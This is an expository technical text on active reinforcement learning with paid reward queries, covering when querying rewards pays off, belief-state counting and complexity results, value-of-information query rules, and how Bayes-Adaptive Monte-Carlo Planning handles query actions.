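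In Late Fork, the agent passes through a chain of states with one available action each before reaching a fork. It has no choice until then, so it should query only at the fork. The environment is equivalent to a two-armed bandit with one round per episode, except that the forced actions add a fixed set of rewards to every episode. Suppose two forced actions lead to a choice between the safe and risky arms from the earlier example, and the agent has 20 episodes. One query at the fork in the first episode has a net gain of 1.21, as before. If the agent instead queries all three of its actions in that episode, it pays 1.5 and learns nothing more that could help it choose, so the net gain falls to 0.21.

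Within an episode, the Late Fork agent takes the forced actions without querying and then queries at the fork, so it does not follow the pattern of querying first and then stopping. The stopping argument still applies across episodes, because each visit to the fork is like another round of the bandit.

Krueger and colleagues had used a similar environment called "long-Y", in which only the last two states are worth querying. In their tests, algorithms that estimated the value of each reward separately did better there than ones that queried every state the same number of times.

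In Early Fork, the agent chooses between two routes in the first state and then follows that route to the end. Each route's value is the sum of its rewards, so every reward affects the choice, and Schulze and Evans conclude that the agent should query everywhere. Whether a particular query is worth making still depends on the query cost c and the number of episodes.

The answers to queries along a route can be valuable only in combination. For example, suppose the agent knows that the left route yields a reward of 1.3 per episode. The right route has two steps, each with a fixed reward that is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.2. Before any queries, the right route's expected total is 1. Learning that the first step's reward is 0.8 raises the expected total to 1.3, which only equals the left route's reward. If the agent also learns that the second step's reward is 0.8, the total is 1.6 and it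 should switch to the right route.

A sensible plan is to take the right route once, query the first step, and query the second only if the first reward is 0.8. The agent gives up 0.3 by leaving the left route for that episode and pays an average of 0.75 for queries, so the plan costs 1.05. With probability 1/4, it finds a route with 0.3 more reward, an average gain of 0.075 per later episode. The plan breaks even with 15 episodes and is worthwhile with more. Querying only the first step would never be worthwhile.

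### Exploring for free before paying

The agent can tell which actions are unavoidable only if it knows where its actions lead. This is one reason to learn the transitions, which it observes for free, before paying for a reward query.

Suppose a robot makes 20 trips, and on each trip it goes through one of two doors and does a task in the room behind it. The left door leads to a room where the task gives rewards like the risky arm, with b = 0.5. The right door leads either to the same room or to another room where the task always gives a reward of 0.5, and the robot's prior gives these two possibilities equal probability. Going through a door gives no reward.

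If both doors lead to the same room, the task there is unavoidable and its reward isn't worth querying. If they lead to different rooms, an answer is worth 0.09 on each later trip, as in the bandit. The robot has two reasonable plans:

- **Query at once.** The robot goes left on the first trip and queries the task. With probability 1/2 the answer is useful on the other 19 trips, so the net gain is 0.5 × 0.09 × 19 − 0.5, or about 0.36.
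- **Explore first.** The robot goes right on the first trip without a query. If it finds the other room, it goes left on the second trip and queries the task there. The net gain is 0.5 × (0.09 × 18 − 0.5), which is 0.56.

Exploring first is better. The robot loses one trip on which it could have used an answer, but half the time it avoids paying for a useless answer.

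## Why can the exact plan not be computed for larger problems?

The examples so far had only one or two unknown quantities, so hand calculation was enough. A computer can solve larger cases by the same method, working back from the last round. The size of the cases it can solve depends on how many different beliefs the agent might form.

### Counting beliefs instead of histories

In a bandit with two unknown Bernoulli arms, the agent can pull either arm in each round without a query, which always gives ⊥, or with a query, which gives 1 or 0. Each arm therefore has three possible results, and each round has six. A planner that followed every history separately would have to follow 6¹⁵ histories, or about 4.7 × 10¹¹, after 15 rounds.

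Many of these histories lead to the same belief, because unqueried pulls don't change it and the order of the answers makes no difference. The agent needs only four counts: the successes and failures it has seen on each arm. With at most T queries, the number of different sets of counts is

(T + 4)(T + 3)(T + 2)(T + 1) / 24,

which is 3,876 for T = 15 and 135,751 for T = 40.

A planner can store one value for each set of counts. Because a bandit agent makes all its queries first, the counts also show which round it has reached while it is still querying. Let n be the number of queries so far, and let μₖ be the mean of arm k given the counts. The value W of a set of counts is the larger of two quantities:

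- (T − n) · max μₖ, if the agent stops querying and pulls the best arm for the remaining rounds;
- the maximum over k of μₖ − c + μₖ · W(after a success on k) + (1 − μₖ) · W(after a failure on k), if it queries again.

At T = 40 this means three short calculations for each of 135,751 entries, which an ordinary laptop can finish in seconds. Schulze and Evans could therefore have computed the Bayes-optimal policy for the two-armed bandits they test, which have up to 40 rounds. They describe it as "hard to compute" and instead compare their planner with a policy that already knows the better arm.

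Krueger and colleagues calculate that a problem with K Bernoulli arms and n rounds has O(n^(2K)) belief states, meaning at most a constant times n^(2K). The exponent grows by two with each arm because each arm adds two counts. The number of states is polynomial in n if K is fixed, but they call the computation "completely prohibitive in practice". One of their test problems has six arms and 10,000 rounds.

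In an MDP, every state-action pair needs its own two counts. Schulze and Evans test random environments with five states and three actions, which makes 15 pairs and 30 counts. Even if the agent knows all the transitions, 100 queries allow up to about 2.6 × 10²⁹ sets of counts. A computer that processed a billion sets per second would need about eight trillion years. If the agent doesn't know the transitions, each pair needs five more counts, one for each possible next state.

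| Problem | Counts | Histories | Different beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two arms, 15 rounds | 4 | 4.7 × 10¹¹ | 3,876 |
| Two arms, 40 rounds | 4 | 1.3 × 10³¹ | 135,751 |
| 15 state-action pairs, 100 steps, known transitions | 30 | up to 2 × 10¹⁶⁵ | up to 2.6 × 10²⁹ |
| Six arms, 10,000 rounds | 12 | about 10¹²⁵⁵³ | 2 × 10³⁹ |

*A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) states that the number of belief states grows exponentially with the horizon, and gives 4^depth for a small example. That is the number of histories, and different histories can lead to the same belief. When a fixed number of counts determines the belief, the number of different beliefs grows only as a power of the horizon, and the table grows much faster when arms or state-action pairs are added. Counts are enough for any prior over fixed success probabilities, but not for rewards that can take any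 real value. The belief can then depend on the exact rewards observed, so no finite table can hold every possible belief.

A high query cost makes the table smaller. In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) study an agent that can pay for evidence before making one final choice. They prove that if the agent is choosing between an arm with a known success probability λ and an unknown arm with a uniform prior, the optimal policy buys at most λ(1 − λ)/c − 3 observations. In a bandit, the agent can use an answer in at most T rounds, so the limit becomes Tλ(1 − λ)/c − 3. With λ = 0.5, T = 40 and c = 0.5, the limit is 17 queries and the table needs only 171 entries. Exact planning is therefore hardest when the query cost is low relative to the reward the agent can gain from the answers.

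### How hard the problem is in general

A better algorithm might avoid visiting every belief. Complexity theory studies whether this is possible by sorting problems according to the time or memory any algorithm would need. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the problem's size, however long it takes. The hardest problems in this class are called PSPACE-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would give one for every problem in PSPACE, but no such algorithm is known.

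Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that finite-horizon planning is PSPACE-complete when the agent observes the state only partially. When the agent sees the full state, planning takes polynomial time. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (2026) puts that time at about K⁴ steps if there are at most K states, K actions and K rounds.

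Planning with paid reward queries can be written as a POMDP whose hidden part is the true environment. This doesn't prove that it is as hard as planning in POMDPs generally, because the hidden part never changes and a special case can be easier than the general problem. For a closely related model from conservation biology, Chadès, Carwardine and colleagues (2012) proved in *MOMDPs* that planning with a prior over a finite list of candidate models is still PSPACE-complete over a finite horizon. In their example, managers of a threatened bird, the Gouldian finch, can observe the state of the population but don't know which of four experts' models describes how it responds to their actions.

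Chadès and colleagues start their proof with a problem in which an agent must work out which of several possible worlds it is in. The agent can ask at most N questions and earns a reward for identifying the right world. They show how to turn any such problem into one of planning with candidate models, so finding the best plan can be as hard as finding the best sequence of questions.

The result also applies to paid reward queries when the transitions are unknown. In the model of Chadès and colleagues, the managers observe states but not rewards. An agent whose query cost is higher than any possible gain should never query, so it also observes only states. Planning for paid queries in general must therefore be at least as hard as planning in their model.

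If only the rewards are unknown, the closest results concern slightly different problems. In *Active Model Selection*, Madani, Lizotte and Greiner (2004) consider an agent that spends a fixed budget on flipping coins and then commits to one coin. They prove that choosing the best next flip is NP-hard if some coins cost more to flip than others. Their proof encodes the knapsack problem of fitting the most valuable set of items into a limited space. Active reinforcement learning has a single query cost, so this proof doesn't directly apply.

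Madani and colleagues left the case of equal costs open. Guha (2026), in *Budgeted Bayesian Bandits for Future Utilization*, reports that still no known exact algorithm runs in time polynomial in the total size of the arms' separate tables. The standard method needs the joint table, whose size is the product of the separate tables' sizes. Guha gives an efficient algorithm that guarantees about 43% of the optimal value, but its objective ignores rewards earned during exploration, which count in active reinforcement learning.

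Planning is easier when all transitions and observations are deterministic. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) shows that planning with a prior over a list of environments is then in NP, which means that a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Each environment produces a single path through any fixed plan, so the plan needs no more branches than there are environments on the list. But the list can be long, since fifteen independent rewards with two possible values each already give 2¹⁵, or 32,768, environments.

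In the worst case, even an approximate answer is hard to compute. In *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*, Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) consider the policy whose return is highest in the least favourable of several environments. They prove that computing its value is PSPACE-complete, either exactly or to within a given error. Some problems, such as the two-armed bandit, are much easier.

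*Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction* (Arumugam and Singh, 2022) proposes a measure of difficulty based on how hard it is, in the worst case, for the agent to gather enough information to remove its uncertainty. This measure is awkward to apply when the agent must pay to observe rewards, because an agent that never queries may never remove its uncertainty, however long it acts.

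### Why planning for one assumed environment fails

Reinforcement learning algorithms usually avoid planning over beliefs by using simpler exploration rules. A common one is optimism, in which the agent adds a bonus to uncertain rewards and plans as if these higher values were true. Schulze and Evans point out that an optimistic agent never queries, and neither does one that uses Thompson sampling, because both plan in a single environment whose rewards they treat as known.

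Suppose an optimistic agent faces the safe and risky arms from the earlier example, with b = 0.2 and 20 rounds. It treats the risky arm as good, so it values that arm at 0.8 and the safe arm at 0.5. Querying would reduce the risky arm's score to 0.3, so the agent pulls it without a query. It receives ⊥, so its belief stays the same and it makes the same choice in every round. Its expected total is 20 × 0.32 = 6.4, whereas the safe arm would have given 10.

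When the agent observes rewards for free, optimism tends to correct itself. If the agent overestimates an arm, it pulls that arm, sees disappointing rewards and lowers its estimate. When the agent has to pay to see rewards and doesn't query, it learns nothing from pulling an uncertain arm, so the optimism bonus that led it to that arm never shrinks.

A Thompson sampler would draw "good" in a fifth of the rounds, so on average it would pull the risky arm four times. Each pull lowers the expected reward by 0.18 and gives no information, so the sampler's expected total is 9.28.

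Temporal-difference learning doesn't need a model of the environment. The agent keeps an estimate of the return that follows each action in each state. After each step, it moves the estimate towards the reward it received plus its estimate of the return from then on. Suppose it treats (a, 0) and (a, 1), action a without and with a query, as separate actions. Both have the same average reward and lead to the same next states, so the true value of the queried version is always lower by the query cost c. Schulze and Evans conclude that the learner comes to avoid querying any action, even if it needs to query some of them many times.

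A query improves the agent's information, but the learner's estimates don't reflect this. Its state doesn't include its belief, so its estimates for a state are the same whether it has good information or none. Including the belief would let the learner represent the benefit of a query, but it would then have to handle the same huge number of belief states as the exact planner.

### Why separate scores for the arms are not enough

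Another approach is to give each arm a score, or index, based only on the agent's evidence about that arm, and choose the arm with the highest score. In an ordinary bandit with independent arms and geometric discounting, the Gittins index makes this optimal, so the agent doesn't have to solve the joint problem. If such an index existed for paid queries, the agent could plan for each arm separately, using only that arm's two counts.

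Hay and colleagues give an example that rules this out for problems where the agent pays for evidence before making a final choice. Option 1 is worth −1.5 or 1.5, with equal probability. Option 2 is worth 0.25 or 1.75, also with equal probability. Option 3 has a known value. For 0.2, the agent can find out the exact value of option 1 or option 2, and it can then pay again or choose. Working back through the possible answers gives these expected net values:

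| Known value of option 3 | Choose at once | Inspect option 1 first | Inspect option 2 first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | **1.05** | 1.01 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.14 | **1.20** |

The agent should inspect option 1 first when option 3 is worth 0, but option 2 first when option 3 is worth 1, because it then has a good alternative if the result is bad. The evidence about options 1 and 2 is the same in both cases, so their index scores would be the same too and couldn't produce both orderings.

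Krueger and colleagues use this example to argue that no index strategy can be optimal for paid reward queries. Their setting differs in that the agent also earns a reward while it queries, but this matters little when the horizon is long. With 1,000 rounds and a query cost of 200, the expected totals are close to 1,000 times those in the table. The two orders of inspection then differ by about 37 in the first case and 62 in the second, while the rewards from the one or two query rounds change the totals by only a few points.

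The effect also occurs with ordinary Beta beliefs. Madani and colleagues consider an agent that has one coin flip left before it must choose a coin. If its beliefs about two coins are Beta(1, 1) and Beta(5, 3), it should flip the first. Adding a third coin with a belief of Beta(17, 9) makes the second coin the better one to flip. The third coin has a mean of about 0.654. One success would raise the mean of either other coin to 2/3, just above it, and the second coin is more likely to produce that success.

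### Simulating a few query rules

Krueger and colleagues propose Simulated Query Rollout, which chooses among a few simple query rules instead of searching for the best plan. In their tests, the agent queries each state-action pair on its first N visits, and the rules differ only in N. The agent chooses its ordinary actions by Thompson sampling, drawing an environment at the start of each episode and following the best policy for it.

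To compare the candidate values of N, the agent does the following:

1. It draws possible environments from its current belief.
2. In each one, it simulates its own learning and behaviour over all the episodes, querying according to the rule and updating its simulated belief after each answer.
3. It averages the returns, after subtracting the query costs, and adopts the N with the highest average.

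Unlike plain Thompson sampling, this method can account for the benefit of a query, because the simulated agent isn't told which environment it is in and collects more reward after it learns. The simulations also run to the end, so they include the many later episodes in which an answer is useful. But simulating a whole learning process for every rule in every sampled environment takes a lot of computation, so the agent can compare only a few rules. An approximate version is faster because the simulated agent learns the queried rewards directly, without visiting the states. The agent can rerun this version before every episode to adjust N to the time remaining.

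One value of N for the whole environment can't distinguish useful queries from useless ones. If N is 5, the agent also pays five times for the reward of an unavoidable action. Krueger and colleagues therefore test rules that estimate a value of information (VOI) separately for each state-action pair:

VOI(s, a) = E[return of an informed agent − return of an ignorant agent].

The average is over environments drawn from the belief. In the greedy version, the ignorant agent has the current belief, and the informed agent also knows the reward of (s, a). In the omniscient version, both agents know every other reward, but only the informed agent knows the reward of (s, a). For an unavoidable action, both versions are zero if the rewards are independent.

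Greedy and omniscient VOI can disagree when answers are useful only in combination. In the earlier two-route example, the left route yields 1.3 and the right route has two steps worth 0.8 or 0.2 each. Learning the value of one step can at best make the routes equal in expected value, so each step's greedy VOI is zero. Each step's omniscient VOI is 0.075 per episode, because the other step is worth 0.8 half the time, and learning this one is then worth 0.15. Knowing both steps is also worth only 0.075 per episode, so adding their omniscient VOIs counts the benefit twice.

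The agent then sets a number of queries for each pair:

N(s, a) = k · (episodes left) · VOI(s, a) / c,

where k controls how eager it is to query. If knowing a reward is worth 0.01 per episode and 4,000 episodes remain, k = 1 allows 40 queries at a cost of 1 each, or 4 at a cost of 10. In both cases, using the full allowance costs 40, which is the entire estimated gain from knowing the reward perfectly. With k = 1, the rule can therefore spend everything it expects the information to be worth.

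### Results on the chain and the long-Y

Krueger and colleagues compared these methods over 4,096 episodes, with query costs of 1 and 10. Their chain environment and the long-Y described earlier both have ten steps, and the chain gives a reward only at the end. The agent started with an independent normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1 for each reward, and the VOI rules used k = 1. For comparison, they also ran agents with fixed query limits based on 25 queries per state-action pair, a number the researchers had tuned by hand in earlier experiments.

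The VOI rules did better than the approximate version of Simulated Query Rollout on the long-Y, where most states are unavoidable. On the chain, they earned more reward before query costs but made so many queries that they did worse overall. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a smaller k might help, which fits the arithmetic above. Results on a four-by-four grid were similar to those on the chain.

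With the VOI rules, the agent also made relatively few of its queries in the early episodes, when the answers would have been useful for longest. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to basing each estimate on a single sampled environment. Knowing a reward can be valuable on average but make no difference in many of the environments the agent might sample, so one sample often gives the agent no reason to query.

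An agent that never queried did remarkably well on the chain with a query cost of 10. Krueger and colleagues think this was probably because the task was difficult and the prior was too optimistic about its rewards. They conclude that updating the query rule during learning and treating state-action pairs differently helps, but caution that the tests are not "a rigorous evaluation of the strength of the proposed algorithms".

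## How does Monte-Carlo tree search handle query actions?

Simulated Query Rollout compares a few query rules written in advance. Monte-Carlo tree search also plans by simulation, but it chooses an action separately after each possible sequence of answers, so it can find plans such as "query again only after a failure" without anyone proposing them. The search starts from the agent's current belief state and grows a tree of possible futures, running most of its simulations on branches that have given high returns so far.

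Schulze and Evans adapted Bayes-Adaptive Monte-Carlo Planning (BAMCP), a search algorithm that Guez and colleagues published in 2012 for ordinary reinforcement learning. In the original version, the agent knows the reward function and is uncertain only about the transitions. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) extends BAMCP to tasks specified in a formal logic.

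### One simulation from start to finish

Each node of the tree stands for a state together with a history h, the list of moves and observations so far. The history determines the belief by Bayes' rule, so each node represents a belief state. For every action a at a node, BAMCP stores N(h, a), the number of simulations that have taken the action there, and Q(h, a), their average return from that point on. One simulation has five steps:

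1. **Draw an environment.** BAMCP draws one possible environment θ from the agent's current belief and uses it for the whole simulation.
2. **Descend the tree.** At each node, BAMCP takes the action with the highest value of Q(h, a) + u · √(ln N(h) / N(h, a)). Here N(h) is the number of earlier simulations that passed through the node, and u is a constant that controls exploration. BAMCP then draws the next state from θ and moves to the matching child node.
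3. **Add a leaf.** When the simulation reaches a history that is not yet in the tree, BAMCP adds one node for it.
4. **Run the rollout.** From the new node onwards, a simple policy chooses the actions until the simulation ends. This part adds no nodes.
5. **Average the return back up.** For each action taken inside the tree, BAMCP adds up the rewards R from that point on, increases N(h, a) by one, and changes Q(h, a) by (R − Q(h, a)) / N(h, a). Q(h, a) is then the average over all simulations that took the action there.

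When the planning time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest Q at the root. It observes the real result, updates its real belief and starts a new search.

The rule in step 2 is UCT ("upper confidence bounds applied to trees"). *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (Kocsis and Szepesvári, 2006) introduced it, treating each node as a separate bandit whose arms are the available actions. The first term is higher for actions that have done well, and the second is a bonus that is higher for actions with few trials. The bonus is unlimited for an untried action, so the search tries every action at least once. It also grows slowly while an action is not chosen, so the search eventually returns to that action.

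Guez and colleagues illustrate the first four simulations with two actions, a₁ and a₂. The numbers here use a discount factor of 0.95 and u = 3, as in their experiments. The first simulation takes a₁, the second takes a₂, and both return 0. The third takes a₁ again and finds a reward of 2 one step later, which is discounted to 1.9, so the average for a₁ rises to 0.95. The scores are now 3.17 for a₁ (0.95 + 3√(ln 3 / 2)) and 3.14 for a₂ (3√(ln 3)).

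The fourth simulation therefore takes a₁ and receives a reward of 2 three steps later, or 1.71 after discounting. This brings the average for a₁ to 1.20. The scores are then 3.24 for a₁ and 3.53 for a₂, so the fifth simulation would try a₂ again even though a₂ has never produced a reward.

Wu (2026) argues in *Is Monte Carlo Tree Search Just Every-Visit Monte Carlo Control?* that the usual names for these steps make the method sound more complicated than it is. Steps 2 to 4 produce one simulated trajectory, and step 5 averages its returns. The tree records where the search has enough information to choose actions better than the rollout policy does.

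### Cheaper simulations

Early in a search, most of each simulation is rollout, so the quality of the rollout policy matters. Random actions may be good enough when rewards are easy to find, but they rarely complete a long sequence of correct moves. BAMCP therefore uses Q-learning to estimate returns from the agent's real experience, and bases its rollout policy on these estimates, which take almost no time to look up. In their experiments, Guez and colleagues had the rollout policy choose the action with the highest estimate half the time and act at random otherwise, because always following the estimates could rely too heavily on what the agent already knew.

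Drawing a complete environment for each simulation can be slow. In one test maze with 264 states, a single simulation needs the transition probabilities for only some of the states. BAMCP uses lazy sampling, which draws each unknown quantity only when the simulation first needs it. This made planning in the maze 35 times faster. BAMCP can draw the quantities separately if the belief treats them as independent; otherwise, it draws each new one conditional on those it has already drawn.

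### Why one draw per simulation is enough

BAMCP uses root sampling, the single draw in step 1, so it does no belief updates inside the tree. David Silver and Joel Veness introduced root sampling in 2010 in a planner for POMDPs. The most direct way to apply UCT to a Bayes-adaptive MDP would be to update the belief at every node and draw the next state from the updated belief. This takes a lot of computation, because each simulation passes through many nodes and Bayes' rule may be hard to apply at each one.

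With root sampling, BAMCP draws one environment for each simulation, but it chooses actions from averages over all the simulations that have reached a node, each with its own environment. The simulated agent therefore has to act without knowing which environment it is in. This avoids the mistake of Thompson sampling, which also draws one environment but then chooses the best actions for it.

The risky arm from the earlier example shows why the beliefs come out right. It gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 if it is good and 0.2 if it is bad, and the agent starts with b = 0.5. Suppose 1,000 simulations pull the arm and observe its reward. On average, they divide as follows:

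| Simulations | Good arm drawn | Bad arm drawn | Share with a good arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 500 | 500 | 0.5 |
| Those that see a reward of 1 | 400 | 100 | 0.8 |
| Those that see a reward of 0 | 100 | 400 | 0.2 |

The simulations in which the observed reward is 1 all move to the same child node, and 80% of them have a good arm. This is the posterior that Bayes' rule gives after one success. BAMCP gets this proportion without calculating the posterior, because simulations with a good arm produce more successes and so reach that node more often.

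Guez and colleagues prove the general result as a lemma about transitions. It states that, under any policy, each history is as likely with root sampling as with full belief updates, and that the sampled environments reaching a node follow the true posterior there. The proof goes one step of the history at a time. At the root, the claim is true because BAMCP draws from the current belief. Now suppose it is true at a node with history h, where environment θ has probability b_h(θ). A simulation that takes action a there moves to next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a, θ). Among the simulations that arrive at s′, the share with environment θ is therefore proportional to

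b_h(θ) · P(s′ | s, a, θ),

which is Bayes' rule. The claim is then true at the child node as well, and so on down the tree.

This step requires that the choice of action at a node not depend on the environment drawn for the current simulation. If simulations pulled an arm more often when it was good, too many of the simulations reaching the nodes below would have a good arm, even before any reward was observed. BAMCP meets this requirement because it chooses actions using stored counts and averages from earlier simulations.

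The lemma is about probabilities, so a node reached by only ten simulations contains a rough sample of its posterior. The lemma also requires next states to be drawn exactly as the sampled environment specifies. *Bayes Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search for Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2024) points out that a common technique for continuous spaces violates this requirement.

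### Adding the query moves

To use BAMCP with reward queries, Schulze and Evans extend the belief to cover rewards as well as transitions, so each simulation draws an environment with its own reward function. At each node, UCT chooses among the moves (a, 0) and (a, 1) for every action a, where 1 means querying the reward and 0 means not querying it.

The queried and unqueried versions of an action lead to different parts of the tree. The queried version has a separate child for each combination of reward and next state. Without a query, the history records the null reward ⊥, so the children differ only in the next state. In a bandit with rewards of 0 or 1, a queried pull has two children and an unqueried pull has one.

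The simulation adds the reward to the return whether or not the agent queried, and subtracts the query cost c if it did. The rollout policy never queries. It doesn't learn from the rewards it would see, so a query would only lower the return by c.

Suppose five rounds remain in the bandit with the safe and risky arms, a query costs 0.5, and the simulation has drawn a good risky arm. UCT chooses to pull and query it, and the simulated reward is 1. This leads to a new child node, "queried the risky arm and saw 1", which BAMCP adds to the tree. The rollout plays the last four rounds and collects, say, 2.5. The return for the query move is 1 − 0.5 + 2.5 = 3. If the returns from nine earlier simulations of this move averaged 2.2, the average is now 2.28.

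If UCT had chosen the same pull without a query, and the rewards had been the same, the return would have been 3.5.

BAMCP generates the rewards in its simulations, so it can include a reward in the return even if the simulated agent has not seen it. In the example, an unqueried pull of the risky arm succeeds in about 500 of 1,000 simulations, so it contributes 0.5 to the average return. This is the arm's mean reward under the belief, as the Bellman equation requires.

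An unqueried reward must not affect which child node the simulation moves to. Without a query, all 1,000 simulations move to the same child node, half with a good arm and half with a bad one, so the belief there is still 0.5. Root sampling therefore remains correct with paid queries, because an unqueried reward leaves the mix of environments unchanged and a queried one changes it exactly as the belief update for i = 1 requires. If the tree had separate branches for unqueried rewards, the simulated agent could switch arms after a failure it hadn't observed, and a query would never seem worth its cost.

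BAMCP adds at most one node per simulation. With the 200,000 simulations that Schulze and Evans use, it can therefore visit only a tiny fraction of the possible histories, even in a two-armed bandit with 15 rounds. Combining histories that lead to the same belief helps an exact planner enormously, but it improved BAMCP only marginally when Guez and colleagues tried it. They explain that UCT tends to concentrate on one of several equivalent paths anyway.

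### Early results with free rewards

In 2012, Guez and colleagues compared BAMCP with earlier Bayesian methods in four standard environments. The agent had to learn the transitions and saw its rewards for free. Double-loop has nine states arranged in two loops, one more rewarding than the other. Grid5 and Grid10 are square grids with a single rewarding cell at the far end from the start. In Dearden's Maze, the agent collects up to three flags and earns a reward for delivering them. The table shows total reward, with the best competing result for each environment:

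| Environment | Steps | BAMCP | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-loop | 1,000 | 387.6 | 386 (BEB) |
| Grid5 | 1,000 | 72.9 | 67.5 (BEB) |
| Grid10 | 2,000 | 32.7 | 21.8 (SBOSS) |
| Dearden's Maze | 20,000 | 965.2 | 817.6 (Bayes VPI+MIX) |

BEB plans with the average environment and adds an exploration bonus, while SBOSS combines several sampled environments optimistically. The Bayes VPI+MIX result comes from older work that didn't report planning times. SBOSS scored 671.3 in the maze, the next best result among the methods that Guez and colleagues ran themselves with a limit of 1.5 seconds per step.

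BAMCP's lead in Double-loop is about the size of the margin of error, but it is much bigger in the larger environments. BAMCP used the same exploration constant throughout, whereas BEB needed a different bonus in each environment to do its best. The maze also shows an advantage of averaging simulated returns. Another tree search, BFS3, scored only 240.9 there. It chooses actions by upper bounds on their value, which stay too high until the tree is deep enough to contain a whole solution. In BAMCP, one successful simulation immediately raises the averages along its path. However, Schulze and Evans later found that BAMCP's score dropped rapidly when they made the loops in Double-loop longer than the original four states.

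A further test used an infinite grid where each cell contains a reward of 1 or nothing. The agent can move freely and collects each reward once. Every column i has a hidden number pᵢ, every row j has a hidden number qⱼ, and a cell contains a reward with probability pᵢqⱼ. When the agent finds a reward, it therefore also learns about the other cells in that row and column.

Each observation depends on a product of two unknown numbers, so the posterior has no simple formula and the agent has to approximate it with a slow sampling procedure. BAMCP runs this procedure only at the root, whereas a search that updated beliefs inside the tree would have to run it at every node. Lazy sampling is essential because a complete environment has infinitely many cells.

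Guez and colleagues drew the column numbers from Beta(1, 2) and the row numbers from Beta(2, 1). They gave one agent this correct prior and another a prior with the rows and columns swapped. Both priors initially give each cell a 2/9 chance of containing a reward, so the wrong prior misleads the agent only about how rewards are arranged. The agent with the correct prior still collected more reward over 200 steps. Extra planning time also improved performance. Nobody knows the Bayes-optimal policy for this grid, so the test can't show how close BAMCP came to it.

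### What the convergence theorem guarantees

With a discount factor γ below 1, BAMCP stops each simulation once the largest possible discounted reward falls below a chosen precision ε. The omitted rewards total at most ε/(1 − γ), which is 20ε when γ = 0.95. Guez and colleagues state that, if the exploration constant u is large enough, the probability that the root value differs from the Bayes-optimal value by more than this amount shrinks to zero as the number of simulations n grows. They also state that the bias eventually falls in proportion to log(n)/n. Schulze and Evans say that their version for paid queries also converges to the Bayes-optimal policy.

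The theorem holds when the constant u is large enough, for example when it is above R_max/(1 − γ), where R_max is the largest reward. With R_max = 1 and γ = 0.95, this threshold is 20, but the experiments used u = 3. Their good results are therefore more evidence of how the algorithm performs in practice than an illustration of the theorem.

The proof that BAMCP converges has two parts. The root-sampling lemma shows that BAMCP's simulations have the same probabilities as those of UCT with full belief updates. The second part relies on Kocsis and Szepesvári's proof that UCT converges. *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Shah, Xie and Xu, 2019) showed that the UCT proof is incomplete. That proof needs the average return at each node to settle around its expected value exponentially fast, but the argument for this assumes a kind of independence that doesn't hold, because what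 happens below a node depends on the results of earlier simulations.

Shah and colleagues proved convergence for a modified search. Its bonus is proportional to N(h)^(1/4)/√N(h, a), which grows faster than the logarithmic bonus. Its sampling error falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of simulations, so halving the error takes about four times as many simulations. Their result covers only environments with deterministic transitions, according to *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026). The answer to a query is random to the agent, so planning over beliefs needs a version for random transitions. *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions* (2025) extends the analysis to that case, and *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2024) obtains the 1/√n rate for related searches. A search with a suitably changed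 bonus therefore has a firmer guarantee than the original BAMCP of Guez and colleagues.

### How long convergence can take

Even a correct convergence theorem may be little help in predicting how well a search performs when it has to stop after a second or a day. Coquelin and Munos (2007) constructed an example in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* where UCT takes extraordinarily long to find the best path. At each of D steps, the agent can leave or continue. With D = 16, leaving at the first step gives a reward of 15/16, at the second 14/16, and so on down to 0 at the last step. Continuing all 16 times gives a reward of 1.

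Until the search has reached the final reward, everything it finds by continuing is worse than leaving at once, so it spends nearly all its simulations on leaving. The same happens at each later step, so simulations that get far along the path are extremely rare. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrects an oversight in the original proof and calculates that when D = 16, UCT needs at least e^(e²⁵) simulations, a number with about 31 billion digits. A complete tree with two actions and 16 steps has only 65,536 paths, so a search that tried them all would finish quickly.

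Coquelin and Munos trace the problem to the upper confidence bound, which is the average return plus a bonus. For an ordinary bandit arm, this score is very likely to be above the arm's true value. In a tree, a node's average return also depends on how well the search has chosen below it, so if the search has chosen badly so far, the score can be far below the node's true value. They also give a version with valid bounds, but it explores the actions near the root almost equally for a time that grows exponentially with the depth of the tree.

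BAMCP can also converge slowly in a simple bandit when the two options are nearly equal. Guez and colleagues tested it on a choice between a fixed reward of 0.5 and an unknown arm with free observations, and compared its decisions with the Gittins index, which gives the exact answer. With a belief of Beta(17, 19), the unknown arm has a mean of 0.47, but pulling it is optimal because of what the agent may learn. Pulling it first has a value of 10.088, against 10.0836 for taking the fixed reward first. A wrong choice here lowers the agent's expected return by less than 0.005, so slow convergence does little harm.

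Missing a worthwhile query can lower the agent's expected return much more. In the earlier 20-round example, never querying lowers it by 1.21. The search also has a difficulty like the one in Coquelin and Munos's example, because a query lowers the return at once and raises it later only if the agent makes good use of the answer. In Schulze and Evans's 30-round test, BAMCP almost never queried.

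## Why does the standard search almost never choose to query?

Schulze and Evans tested BAMCP on a two-armed Bernoulli bandit with success probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. Each query cost 0.5. The agent knew the number of rounds and started with a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior on each arm's success probability. Schulze and Evans ran BAMCP with 200,000 simulations and chose its exploration constant u by grid search. They averaged the returns over 100 runs for horizons T of up to 40 rounds, and also recorded how often the agent queried in each round at T = 30 and T = 50.

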